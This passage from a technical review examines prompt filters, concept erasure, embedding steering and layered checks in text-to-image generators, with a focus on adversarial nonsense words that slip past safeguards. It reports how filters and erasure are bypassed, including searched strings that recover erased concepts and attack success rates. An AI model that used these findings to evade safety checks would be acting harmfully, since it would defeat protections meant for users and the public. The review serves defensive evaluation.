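3. The new layer weights each token of the prompt by its relevance to the concept and combines the token vectors. For the concept "cat", the vector at "cat" should get most of the weight and the vector at "sofa" very little.
4. Training moves the combined vector towards the concept's vector if the prompt contains the concept, and away from it otherwise.
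5. In use, the filter repeats steps 2 and 3 for every concept on its list and blocks the prompt if any combined vector is close enough to its concept.

Developers can add a concept to the list without retraining. The table shows how often each filter was right about 145 concepts not used in training.

| Filter | Forbidden word itself | Synonym | Odd string in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
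| CLIP similarity | 67.2% | 57.2% | 53.3% |
| Large language model | 74.6% | 75.7% | 86.2% |
| Latent Guard | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |

The twins were essential. Liu and colleagues also measured how often the filter rated a random hostile prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one. When odd strings replaced the training concepts, it did so 91% of the time with the twins and 59% without them. The layer is also fast, taking about a millisecond to check a prompt against 578 concepts.

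The language model did better than Latent Guard on odd strings, although it had only the text and not the generator's vectors. It also did better on odd strings than on the forbidden words themselves. It may have treated any odd string as suspicious. That would help in this test, where the harmless prompts were all ordinary sentences, but it would wrongly flag a user who types "skogum".

Liu and colleagues report overall accuracy instead of a false-positive rate. If Latent Guard made errors equally often on hostile and harmless prompts, it would have blocked about 18% of the harmless ones. It should block ordinary users' prompts less often than that, because the harmless prompts in the test were near copies of the hostile ones.

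### Turning the embedding back into words

A filter can also turn the embedding back into a sentence and check the sentence. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GuardT2I*, adapted a language model to take the generator's text vectors as input and write out the prompt they stand for. They trained it to reconstruct 10 million captions from their vectors, so the training needed no hostile prompts.

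If the encoder placed "thwif" near "cat", the language model might turn the vectors for "a thwif on a sofa" into "a cat on a sofa". GuardT2I then searches the recovered sentence for 25 forbidden words and measures how similar it is to what the user typed. An ordinary prompt should come back almost unchanged, so a large difference is a warning sign. The checks take about 0.06 seconds and run alongside the generator, which needs about 18 seconds for a picture.

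Yang and colleagues set the filter to catch 95% of the hostile prompts in each of six collections and measured its false positive rate. The rate averaged 19%, compared with 28% for OpenAI's moderation service, but ranged from 0.35% to 42% across collections. OpenAI's service did better on two of the six.

The word list contributed little. On the same ranking measure that Liu and colleagues used, the list alone scored 60%, the similarity check alone 95%, and the two together 96%. GuardT2I therefore relies mainly on the mismatch between the typed prompt and the recovered one, so it can flag harmless nonsense words. If it recovered "a forest" from "a skogum", the mismatch would look just like the one for "thwif". Yang and colleagues acknowledge false alarms on rare terms but consider them less harmful because the generator has difficulty drawing such terms anyway. That is true of some terms,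 but Stable Diffusion easily drew forests for "skogum".

*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested GuardT2I again alongside its own filter, which uses only the vector at the end marker. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, that vector and its copies in the padding determine most of the picture. A three-layer network turns the vector into a safety score. Qi and colleagues trained the network on roughly 80% of a collection of 9,275 harmless captions, 8,585 hostile prompts in readable language and 2,000 hostile prompts full of meaningless symbols.

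The table shows results on three collections of mostly unreadable hostile prompts and two collections of harmless captions. SafeGuider's training examples came from the first collection of each kind, but the test used other prompts from those collections.

| Filter | Unreadable hostile prompts missed | Harmless captions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 30.3%, 25.9%, 70.2% | 1.0%, 1.0% |
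| Microsoft Azure | 15.5%, 2.1%, 35.3% | 2.0%, 0.15% |
| GuardT2I | 17.7%, 0.8%, 11.0% | 72.8%, 47.7% |
| SafeGuider | 1.1%, 0.01%, 0.5% | 0.7%, 0.15% |

GuardT2I did far worse on harmless captions here than in its developers' own test. Qi and colleagues were promoting a competing filter, and a different threshold could account for part of the gap. The check may also be sensitive to caption style, since any rewording in the recovered sentence counts against the prompt.

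When SafeGuider flags a prompt, it searches for tokens whose removal makes the prompt score as safe while keeping its end-marker vector similar to the original. The generator then draws from the shortened prompt, so a false positive gives the user an altered picture instead of a refusal. The full procedure added about 12 seconds per prompt to the 65 seconds that generation took on the researchers' machine.

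SafeGuider's low false-positive rates apply only to photo captions. Its training data contained thousands of strange hostile prompts and ordinary harmless ones, but apparently no strange harmless ones. A network can do well on such data just by detecting strangeness.

One of the paper's measurements suggests that this may be happening. Qi and colleagues compared the end-marker vectors of the three groups of prompts on a scale where 0 means two groups are indistinguishable. Readable hostile prompts were 0.50 from harmless captions. Unreadable hostile prompts were 0.99 from harmless captions and 1.00 from the readable hostile ones. If the vectors mainly recorded forbidden meanings, the two hostile groups should have been close together.

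### Two subspaces and one token at a time

Latent Guard and SafeGuider classify the prompt as a whole, although often only a word or two is forbidden. *PurifyGen* (Cao, Xie et al., 2025) assesses each token separately and changes only the risky ones. It doesn't simply measure a token's cosine similarity to forbidden anchors, because an embedding can be close to both safe and unsafe directions, or to neither.

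Their method needs no training. The developer writes a list of forbidden concepts and a list of clean ones that contrast with them. The embeddings of each list span a subspace, which is the set of all the vectors that can be made by scaling and adding them. PurifyGen compares how much of a token's vector lies outside each subspace:

risky if |p − p_F| ≤ |p − p_C|

Here p is the token's vector, p_F is its part in the forbidden subspace, and p_C is its part in the clean subspace.

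Suppose vectors have three numbers, the forbidden subspace for cats is the first axis, and the clean subspace is the second. Let "thwif" have the vector (2, 1, 4). The part outside the forbidden subspace is (0, 1, 4), with length 4.12, and the part outside the clean subspace is (2, 0, 4), with length 4.47. The first is shorter, so the token is closer to the forbidden subspace and is classed as risky. Its cosine with the first axis is only 0.44, so a similarity filter with a threshold of 0.5 would let it through.

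PurifyGen repairs the token by removing the forbidden part and adding the part inside the clean subspace, which turns (2, 1, 4) into (0, 1, 4) + (0, 1, 0) = (0, 2, 4). Tokens that pass the test keep their original vectors.

This rule does not solve the problem that Cao and colleagues raise about cosines. By Pythagoras, the squared lengths of the parts of a vector inside and outside a subspace add up to the squared length of the whole vector, so a token with less of its vector outside the forbidden subspace has more of it inside. PurifyGen in effect compares two options, and it must assign a token to one of them even if the token is close to neither. In the same toy space, let "nkblq" be (0.3, 0.2, 4). The two lengths are 4.005 and 4.011, so this token is also classed as risky, by a margin of 0.006.

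Such a mistake does much less harm here than in a filter that blocks prompts. The repair turns "nkblq" into (0, 0.4, 4), which is almost the same vector, so the picture should hardly change. The repair would remove more from a harmless word with a large forbidden part. For example, if cats were forbidden, "cat's-eye marble" might come out as a plain marble.

Cao and colleagues tested PurifyGen on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five collections of hostile prompts. The share that still produced a forbidden picture fell in all of them:

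| Collection | Without PurifyGen | With PurifyGen |
|---|---|---|
| I2P (readable, written by people) | 17.8% | 2.8% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 83.1% | 12.6% |
| UnlearnDiff | 69.7% | 17.4% |
| P4D | 98.7% | 37.7% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 95.7% | 55.3% |

Qi and colleagues class three prompt collections, Ring-A-Bell, P4D and MMA-Diffusion, as full of meaningless symbols. PurifyGen works well on one of them but leaves more than half of another intact, so it is weakest on some of the prompts that matter most here. Part of the reason may be that the repair leaves the end marker and its padding copies unchanged, which would keep in place most of what determines the picture in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

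The paper reports picture quality for harmless prompts but no false-positive rate. On 1,000 ordinary captions, the average match between caption and picture, measured as a CLIP cosine multiplied by 100, fell from 31.3 to 30.5. Generation took 9.8 seconds per picture, compared with about 6.8 for methods that edit the generator's weights in advance.

### Many neighbours instead of one threshold

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, object to similarity filters because an attacker only has to push one score below the threshold, and each refusal shows the attacker that the attempt failed. Their system compares the prompt with many examples at once and never refuses.

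A small trained network reshapes the prompt's CLIP embedding so that hostile and harmless prompts separate more cleanly. The system then finds the 11 most similar forbidden examples and the 11 most similar harmless ones in a stored bank, and reduces each set to one number. A second small network turns the two numbers into a safety score between 0 and 1.

Comparing a prompt with many neighbours can reduce both wrongly blocked prompts and missed ones. Suppose a cat filter blocks any prompt whose cosine with its nearest forbidden example is above 0.5. "A cat's-eye marble" might score 0.60 with its nearest example, because of the shared word, and average 0.20 with the next ten. "Thwif" might score 0.45 with its nearest and average 0.40 with the next ten. The filter would block the marble and let "thwif" through. Averaged over all 11 neighbours, the marble scores 0.24 and "thwif" scores 0.40,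 so a cutoff between the two would block only "thwif". Zhang and colleagues found that 11 neighbours worked best. With 20 or more, the search brought in concepts that had little to do with the prompt.

If the score is too low, the system generates the picture but doesn't show it yet. It divides the picture into patches, alters them one at a time, and measures how much each change reduces the similarity to the forbidden neighbours. It then blurs the patches with the largest reductions. The user gets a partly blurred picture, which reveals less about the filter's boundary than a refusal would.

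On one test collection of hostile prompts containing made-up words, the system removed 98.4% of the nudity that a detector had counted in Stable Diffusion's pictures, compared with 71.4% for Stable Diffusion's own safety checker. In another of the paper's tests on nonsense prompts, the system flagged 99% of the prompts, but about 20% of the pictures still set off the safety checker after blurring. Blurring may hide body parts from a detector without changing the overall impression that the checker measures.

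Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. By its own rule, raising the threshold should send more prompts to the blurring stage, but in the results it sends fewer, down from 98% to 91% for one collection. Blocking every flagged prompt outright removed only 74.5% of the nudity, although the system flagged about 99% of such prompts elsewhere. The main results may still be right, but the paper doesn't reliably show how much each part of the system contributes.

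Zhang and colleagues don't report how many harmless prompts the system flags. On 25,000 ordinary captions, the average score for how well pictures matched their captions fell only from 24.56 to 24.45. But if blurring lowered a picture's score by two points, that drop of 0.11 would mean the system had blurred about one harmless picture in 18.

### Rejecting unreadable strings

A company could avoid all this machinery by refusing prompts that contain unreadable text. A dictionary check would be the crudest way. A better one uses a language model to estimate how probable each token is, given the tokens before it. The usual summary is perplexity, which is high when the text is improbable:

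perplexity = (p_1 · p_2 · … · p_n)^(−1/n)

If a prompt has 20 tokens and the language model gives each a probability of 0.1, its perplexity is 10. If three of those tokens instead belong to a nonsense word and have a probability of 0.0001 each, the perplexity rises only to about 28, because the 17 ordinary tokens dilute the effect. *Broken-Token* (2025) describes an established remedy, also calculating perplexity over short stretches of the prompt. A five-token stretch containing all three nonsense tokens has a perplexity of about 630.

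The evidence for this approach comes mainly from language models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity threshold works extremely well against unreadable attack strings but poorly against readable ones. In image systems, the filter would likewise stop "thwif" more easily than "maintenance" or "glucose", ordinary words that DALL-E 2 sometimes drew as animals. The paper also warns that code, web addresses and mathematics are naturally improbable and could cause many false positives. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) adds technical documentation, specialist jargon and text in several languages to that list.

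Image prompts contain many unfamiliar words for good reasons. Users type the names of fantasy characters, Finnish nouns and species such as Coxen's fig parrot. They also make typos, which CLIP usually handles well enough to produce the right picture.

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, and 20,000 of them contain a word outside the dictionary, such as a name, a brand, a typo or a word from another language. Suppose also that 50 of those 20,000 are hostile. If the service refuses all 20,000, it stops the 50 hostile prompts but also blocks 19,950 harmless ones, so 99.75% of its refusals are mistakes.

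It would do better to treat an unfamiliar word as a reason for a closer check. The table assumes that the service sends only these 20,000 prompts to a second filter, which catches 95% of the hostile ones. The last three rows use GuardT2I's average false-positive rate, an arbitrary 1%, and SafeGuider's best result.

| What the service does with the 20,000 prompts | Hostile prompts stopped | Harmless prompts stopped | Share of refusals that are mistakes |
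|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses them all | 50 | 19,950 | 99.75% |
| Second filter with 19.26% false positives | about 48 | about 3,840 | 99% |
| Second filter with 1% false positives | about 48 | about 200 | 81% |
| Second filter with 0.15% false positives | about 48 | about 30 | 39% |

Even an excellent second filter makes many mistakes, because only one in 400 of these prompts is hostile. The last row is also too optimistic, because SafeGuider's 0.15% false-positive rate comes from ordinary photo captions, while every prompt in this group contains an unfamiliar word. None of these filters' developers appear to have measured the false-positive rate on harmless prompts with unfamiliar words, which is the figure needed here.

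How much a mistake affects the user depends on what the service does next. A refusal leaves the user without a picture, whereas a question such as "What does a thwif look like?" takes a few seconds to answer. PurifyGen's repair may have no drawback that the user would notice.

### Known strings and new ones

Most of these results come from the same few prompt collections. The tests of all five filters use I2P, a collection of human-written prompts. The tests of GuardT2I, SafeGuider and PurifyGen also use the machine-generated prompts of Ring-A-Bell, P4D and MMA-Diffusion. A high score on a collection is good evidence that a filter will work on other prompts from the same source, but much weaker evidence that it will work on prompts from a new one.

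Latent Guard's accuracy on odd strings fell only from 82.9% to 81.9% when Liu and colleagues switched to new concepts. But the same language model had written all the prompts, and the same method had produced the odd strings. On two outside collections, accuracy fell to 79% and 70%, even though the researchers chose a new threshold for each. Cutting the concept list in half reduced these figures to 60% and 63%, so coverage still depends on someone thinking of the right concepts.

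Attackers who know how a filter works are harder to stop, but filters that use the generator's vectors have an advantage against them. The attacker must find a string that gets past the filter and still produces a forbidden picture, although the filter and the generator receive the same vectors. Yang and colleagues simulated such attacks on GuardT2I. At the attackers' best setting, 62% of the prompts got past the filter and 26% of those produced a forbidden picture, for an overall success rate of 16%. Doubling the length of the search raised the highest success rate to 24%. Qi and colleagues found a maximum success rate of 1.84% against SafeGuider. In both studies, the filter's developers also designed the attacks, so outsiders might do better.

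Developers can prepare filters for new strings by having them check the generator's response instead of the encoder's vectors. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) compares plainly worded hostile prompts with unreadable versions of them in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The two groups form separate clusters in the text embeddings, much as in Qi and colleagues' measurements, but they overlap heavily in the noise the generator predicts. A classifier trained only on the noise from plainly worded prompts could therefore detect the unreadable ones.

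This makes sense, because two strings that lead to the same picture must at some point have a similar effect on the generator. The clusters come from a two-dimensional plot, which can distort distances, but the classifier's success is a different kind of evidence. The drawback is that the check can't run until the generator has started.

*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) reduces that computation by checking the earliest steps. It summarises the generator's early response to the prompt in a few statistics and feeds them to a simple linear classifier. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each generator and each kind of forbidden content, using plain examples of the concept and safe examples but no hostile strings. The classifiers' results on known hostile strings should therefore be a fairer guide to how they will handle new ones.

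*InGuard* (2026) grades prompts from the text encoder's vectors, alters the risky ones and checks an early estimate of the picture. Across five open generators, it reached a safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8% and interfered with harmless requests 57.5% to 73.5% less than a separate filter outside the generator did. These results don't establish how well it withstands hostile rewriting, which the paper lists as a next step, because the 10,000 test prompts are descriptions that the researchers derived from real pictures.

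A filter that works with one generator can also fail with another. *PromptSafe* (2025) trains extra vectors that make a prompt's picture safer, and reports that they transfer well between generators with the same text encoder, such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. On CogVideoX-5B, a video generator with a different design, PurifyGen reduced the share of violent results from 80% to 49%. Qi and colleagues had to retrain SafeGuider on T5's vectors to use it with FLUX.1. When the encoder changes, developers need new test strings as well as a new filter, because a nonsense string that CLIP places near "cat" may be far from it in T5.

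Filters should be tested separately on harmless nonsense. Fraser's 354 strings would be a good start for filters built for Stable Diffusion, since 16 pictures already exist for each string. A researcher could set the filter to block one subject from those pictures, such as dune buggies, and run every string through it. A filter that responds to meaning should flag "crashax" and pass "skogum" and "wtxmtb", while one that responds to strangeness would flag all three.

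## Changing the generator, checking the image and combining checks

Some developers change the generator so that it can no longer draw certain subjects, a method called concept erasure. A generator that cannot draw cats will not draw one for "thwif", even if the word gets past the prompt filter. Others leave the generator alone and check the picture it produces, or replace the prompt with a plainer one before the filter and the generator receive it. None of these methods needs a prompt filter that can interpret an unfamiliar string.

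### How a generator can unlearn a word

Erasure adjusts a finished generator's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Na, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known method called ESD as reducing the difference between the generator's output with the forbidden concept in the prompt and its output with no prompt.

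Suppose the noise estimate for one pixel is 0.3 without a prompt and 0.5 with "cat". Fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) lowers the estimate for "cat" to 0.3. Guidance then multiplies a difference of zero, so "cat" no longer affects the picture. But the training examples contained "cat" and not "thwif". If "thwif" still moves the estimate to 0.4 after fine-tuning, guidance at a strength of 7.5 turns this into 0.3 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 1.05, and the cat may reappear.

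Other methods edit only the cross-attention layers, where regions of the unfinished picture take in the token vectors. *TRACE* (2025) explains that two matrices in each layer determine how words influence the picture, and that erasure can make a forbidden word act like a neutral one.

A toy version with two numbers per token shows what such an edit can miss. Let the weights (2, 1) determine how strongly a token pushes the picture towards a cat:

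| Token | Vector | Push with weights (2, 1) | Push with weights (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| kitten | (0.9, 0.1) | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| thwif | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |

The smallest change that brings "cat" to zero is to replace the weights (2, 1) with (0, 1). This also brings "kitten" close to zero, because its vector is close to that of "cat". "Thwif" produced the cat through the second weight, which the edit does not change, so it is as strong as before. A developer could set both weights to zero, but a real generator also uses those weights for harmless words.

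### Bringing erased concepts back

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a concept remains after erasure. They used seven methods to erase concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4: ten kinds of object, such as golf balls, churches and springer spaniels, and the styles of three artists. They then used an image classifier to check whether the pictures still showed the erased concept.

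Lu and colleagues distinguish avoidance, in which the generator learns to steer away from a concept it could still draw, from removal, in which it loses the ability to draw it. The resulting images can look the same. Given the prompt "image of a dog", a generator with dogs erased draws a coherent picture of something else, but they point out that an ordinary generator also draws a coherent picture for a random string like "asdf hjasfk". The absence of a dog therefore doesn't show that the generator can no longer draw one.

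To find out, they tried to bring each concept back in other ways. One search looked for an embedding that would make the erased generator draw the concept, and another looked for a string of ordinary tokens that would. They also had the original generator run the first five of the 50 steps in drawing the concept, then let the erased generator finish the picture. The figures are the shares of pictures in which the classifier found the concept, except in the last column, which gives a similar score for concepts that should have survived.

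| Method | Concept's name | Best embedding | Best string | Started picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE (edits cross-attention) | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 42.7% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x (fine-tunes cross-attention) | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 37.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u (fine-tunes the wider network) | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 32.5% | 70.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 52.2% |
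| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 52.8% |

The "best string" column is the most relevant to nonsense words. After the UCE edit, the best string brought the concept back about six times as often as the concept's name did. The embedding figures are higher, but users of a text-only service cannot enter an embedding, and many embeddings match no string. The string figures are a worst case because a computer searched for those strings, and a word that somebody makes up would succeed less often.

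Of the two most thorough methods, gradient ascent makes the concept itself less likely, and STEREO combines fine-tuning with a search for strings that still produce the concept. Both resisted the searches well but damaged unrelated concepts much more than other methods did. Lu and colleagues found this trade-off across their tests. For example, a generator changed so that no string leads to a cat may also become worse at drawing churches.

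A concept can also return with an ordinary prompt. When Lu and colleagues added extra noise at each step, the classifier detected the concept in 30.7% of ESD-x's pictures. This figure is inflated because they kept the best of several attempts.

Erasing a concept from a generator, like setting a filter's threshold, requires deciding where to draw the line. Lu and colleagues ask whether a generator that has lost the style of Van Gogh should also lose that of Edvard Munch, and conclude that current methods don't offer that much control. They tested only objects and styles, not abstract ideas such as violence, whose limits are harder to define.

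Fraser's invented words would make a good harmless test. A researcher could erase the concept of dune buggies from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and generate pictures for "crashax" again. If dune buggies still appeared, the model would be connecting the word to them separately from their usual name.

### Leaving the concept out of the training data

A developer can also remove pictures of a concept from the training data. A generator trained without any pictures of cats could not connect "thwif" with cats, so this is more thorough than changing its response to a word after training.

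OpenAI filtered the most explicit pictures out of DALL-E 3's training data, but an early version could still produce sexual content. The filter presumably missed some pictures, and a generator can also build an unfamiliar subject from familiar parts. For example, a generator that had never seen a cat might draw one by putting a small tiger on a sofa.

Broad filters for sexual imagery had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women from the training data, which made the generator less likely to draw women. OpenAI loosened those filters and relied more on narrow ones for the worst material. Correcting a mistake in the training data requires retraining the generator, whereas a prompt filter only needs an update.

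### Steering the embedding during generation

Na and colleagues leave the weights alone and change the prompt's embedding while the picture forms. Their method, Safe Text embedding Guidance, repeats four operations:

1. The generator estimates the noise in the unfinished picture, which gives a rough prediction of the finished one.
2. A safety function, such as an image classifier, scores the prediction.
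3. The system calculates which small change to the text embedding would raise the score most.
4. It makes that change and continues with the new embedding.

In symbols, the change is:

c ← c + ρ · ∇g

Here c is the text embedding, g is the safety score, ∇g is the direction that raises the score fastest, and ρ sets the size of the change. Suppose the embedding is (2, 1). Raising the first number by 1 lowers the safety score by 3 because it makes the picture more cat-like, while the second number has no effect on the score. Then ∇g is (−3, 0), and with ρ = 0.2 the embedding becomes (2, 1) + 0.2 × (−3, 0) = (1.4, 1).

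Since the score depends on the predicted picture, the method doesn't need to recognise "thwif". Na and colleagues tested it on Ring-A-Bell, a prompt collection that Qi and colleagues class as full of meaningless symbols. For prompts meant to produce nudity, the method raised the share of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures that were safe from 8% to between 79% and 92%, depending on the settings.

The detector that supplied the safety function also judged these results. This favours the method, because the detector would probably miss the same unsafe pictures that it missed during generation, so Na and colleagues repeated the evaluation with a different classifier. On prompts about violence, where CLIP supplied the score and a language model judged the pictures, the strongest setting made 77% of SDXL's pictures safe, 70% of FLUX's and 68% of Stable Diffusion 3's.

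The method increased the time to generate a batch of four pictures from 16 seconds to between 24 and 51. It also raised memory use from about 8 to 45 gigabytes, though lower-precision arithmetic halved that figure. On ordinary captions, the match between picture and text fell only slightly, from 31.96 to 31.14, measured as CLIP cosine similarity times 100.

Adding steering to a generator that has already undergone erasure may help less than expected. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports this problem for methods that steer with a list of forbidden words. One of them, Safe Latent Diffusion, adds a guidance term based on the embeddings of those words. This term probably has little effect because an erased generator no longer responds to the forbidden words, even if another string still leads to the concept. Na and colleagues'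 method does not rely on the generator's response to a word. It outperformed the other steering methods when they combined each with an erasure method called DUO.

DALL-E 3 already used a related idea in 2023. When its image classifier flagged a picture as suggestive, the system generated a new one, using the classifier to steer it away from such content. With this method, harmless-looking prompts chosen to provoke suggestive pictures produced them 0.7% of the time.

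### Checking the picture and its own errors

Steering uses an image check during generation, but most products apply one at the end. The best published comparison of image checks and prompt checks is in OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0. OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts meant to produce forbidden pictures and had a grading model judge each result ten times. The grader found that 685 pictures broke the rules. The image check caught 87.3% of these, and the prompt check would have caught 77.2%.

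An image check can miss forbidden content that takes up only a small part of the picture. OpenAI's classifier for DALL-E 3 caught only 48.4% of a set of 64 difficult pictures, many with a small offending area. To retrain it, the engineers pasted a piece of another picture over a fifth of each training picture. They used forbidden pieces in some and harmless pieces in others, so that the classifier would not simply learn to detect pasting. The retrained classifier caught 64.1%, and 78.1% when it examined three overlapping parts of each picture instead of only the centre.

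The check also runs only after the system has done all the computation for the picture. *Concept Corrector* (2025) instead examines the unfinished picture at two points during generation and corrects it if the forbidden concept is appearing. It reports generating pictures 10.9% faster than Safe Latent Diffusion and 75.4% faster than SAFREE, a method that edits risky tokens. Na and colleagues, however, timed Safe Latent Diffusion and SAFREE at almost the same speed, so such comparisons depend on the implementation.

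### Restating the prompt in plain words

A company can also remove the nonsense word by having a language model restate the request in ordinary English and passing only the new text to the filter and the generator. According to *Prompt transformation*, Microsoft's documentation for its DALL-E 3 service, the service always rewrites the prompt, the result can differ each time, and the caller gets the rewritten text back. Anyone using the service can therefore check whether the new text still contains "thwif".

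The filter and the generator both work from the language model's readable sentence. If the model drops "thwif" from "a thwif on a sofa", the generator draws a sofa. If it replaces "thwif" with "cat", even a plain blocklist stops the prompt.

Which of these happens probably depends on why "thwif" led to a cat. If it was an accident in CLIP's embedding space, nothing should lead the language model to the same mistake, and the cat disappears. If it was a real clue, such as a foreign word, the language model may recognise it and write out its meaning. According to The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI*, ChatGPT first translated all non-English prompts for DALL-E 3 into English, though even single words could be translated inaccurately. Under that rule, "hevonen" should reach the generator as "horse", and a filter that blocked horses would catch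 it.

The language model might instead copy "thwif" unchanged, since an unfamiliar word could be a name, and the generator would then receive the same string as before. The company could search the rewritten text for words outside a dictionary and request another version whenever it found one. Refusing every user who types an unfamiliar word would mostly block harmless prompts, but this check would only trigger a second rewrite, which might lose a fantasy character's name.

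The language model can also fail more subtly, by describing the forbidden thing without naming it. "A small animal with whiskers, pointed ears and a long tail" contains no forbidden term but will still produce a cat. Rewriting would then have replaced a nonsense word with a visual synonym.

Before passing prompts to DALL-E 3, ChatGPT replaced the names of public figures with descriptions, so "Lebron James" became "a professional basketball player". But OpenAI's testers found that suggestive keywords could produce a known person without the name. OpenAI also added refusals, a longer blocklist and an image classifier. It then tried 500 early users' prompts that had been likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8%, the image system refused 29.0%, and 0.7% still produced a public figure. The test did not measure the effect of rewriting separately from the other layers.

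Rewriting also alters harmless prompts. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to specify people's appearance when the user had not, and the rewritten version of one request about tiny potato kings included two detailed human beings among the potato citizens.

### How current products combine the layers

OpenAI and its successors to DALL-E 3 have kept the same order of checks, but language models have taken over more of the work:

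| System | Before the picture | After the picture |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 (October 2023) | ChatGPT refusals, text classifiers, blocklists, rewriting | Image classifiers |
| GPT-4o image generation (March 2025) | Chat model refusals, text and image classifiers | Classifiers and a reasoning model |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) | Classifiers, then a reasoning model | The same reasoning model |
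| ChatGPT Images 2.5 (September 2026) | Checks by a language model, then a reasoning model | The same reasoning model |

OpenAI also changed the generator in GPT-4o. It describes the new one as an autoregressive model, which produces its output piece by piece, and says it is built into the chat model. The generator can use everything the chat model has learned about words, so it should be less prone than CLIP's text encoder to giving nonsense words accidental meanings.

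OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports how Images 2.5 handled prompts designed to break OpenAI's rules. The main version drew a harmless picture for 77.0% of them, the checks blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a forbidden picture that the user would have seen. On the same test, a faster version let 1.41% through and Images 2.0 let through 1.64%. None of the differences between these three rates is statistically significant.

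The results depend as much on the test as on the system. In the Images 2.0 system card, published five months earlier, the system let through 27 pictures from 3,112 prompts, or 0.87%. The two figures are for nominally the same product, so comparing companies that write their own test prompts would mean very little.

Google also builds its image models on its language models. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card*, the generator better known as Nano Banana Pro is based on Gemini 3 Pro. The card for a later model, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, describes work with the company's safety teams on evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards.

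XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, an outside evaluation, found that 52% of Nano Banana Pro's results on a collection of risky prompts were safe, compared with 40% for Seedream 4.5, a rival generator. Nano Banana Pro tended to turn risky prompts into safer pictures without refusing, while Seedream 4.5 either blocked the request or produced a much less safe picture. Quietly making a picture safer, like blurring part of it, reveals less about the filter's boundary than a refusal does.

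### What two checks catch together

If two checks make their mistakes independently, a forbidden picture gets through only when both miss it, so the miss rates multiply:

share caught = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

Here p and q are the shares that each check catches alone. For Images 2.0, this gives 1 − 0.127 × 0.228, or 97.1%. OpenAI reports the actual overlap, along with results for the thinking mode, which reasons about the prompt before drawing:

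| Forbidden pictures caught by | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 469 | 173 |
| Image check only | 129 | 184 |
| Prompt check only | 60 | 49 |
| Neither | 27 | 58 |
| Total | 685 | 464 |

In standard mode, the two checks together caught 96.1%. If their misses were independent, there would be about 20. There were 27, a gap at the edge of what chance would produce. In thinking mode, the checks caught 87.5%, essentially the same as the 88.0% expected if their misses were independent.

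These results look close to independent, but the count includes only pictures that the grader recognised as forbidden. If the grader and both checks miss the same kind of picture, it never enters the table. A shared weakness would be plausible in Images 2.0, because one reasoning model checks both the inputs and the finished pictures.

Checks can also share errors through their training. The first labels for DALL-E 3's image classifier came from a text check on the prompts. If a prompt looked innocent but produced a forbidden picture, as a nonsense word can, the label would have trained the classifier to treat such pictures as safe.

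Checks that share no parts can still miss the same pictures if some requests are harder than others. Suppose each of two checks catches 95% of clear cases and 60% of borderline ones, the two kinds are equally common, and the checks are independent within each kind. Each check then catches 77.5% overall. If the checks were also independent overall, the pair would catch 94.9%. Instead, the pair catches 99.75% of the clear cases and 84% of the borderline ones, an average of 91.9%, so it misses 8.1% of cases rather than 5.1%.

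This may be why thinking mode improved safety so little overall. It produced forbidden pictures from 6.7% of prompts, compared with 22.0% in standard mode, because OpenAI trained it to turn such requests into safe ones. But the checks caught a smaller share of what remained, so 0.84% of prompts got past everything, compared with 0.87% in standard mode. The extra layer seems mostly to have removed requests that the later checks would have caught anyway.

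Each added check also blocks some harmless pictures. In OpenAI's test of GPT-4o image generation on prompts modelled on real use, adding the chat model's refusals cut the share of results that broke the rules from 7.1% to 6.8% and raised wrongful refusals from 0.4% to 0.7%. Mediasat's *OpenAI's new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's users create 4 billion images a week across ChatGPT, Codex and the developer interface. If the 2025 rates still applied, the 0.3-point rise would mean about 12 million more wrongful refusals a week at that volume.

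The prompt check probably catches nonsense words at far below its published rate, because OpenAI measured that rate on prompts written to request forbidden pictures, most of them presumably readable. Suppose it caught only 10% of prompts that hide the request in an invented word, while the image check still caught 87.3% of the pictures. Together, they would catch 1 − 0.127 × 0.9, or 88.6%, barely more than the image check alone. About one forbidden picture in nine would get through, compared with one in 25 in OpenAI's test.
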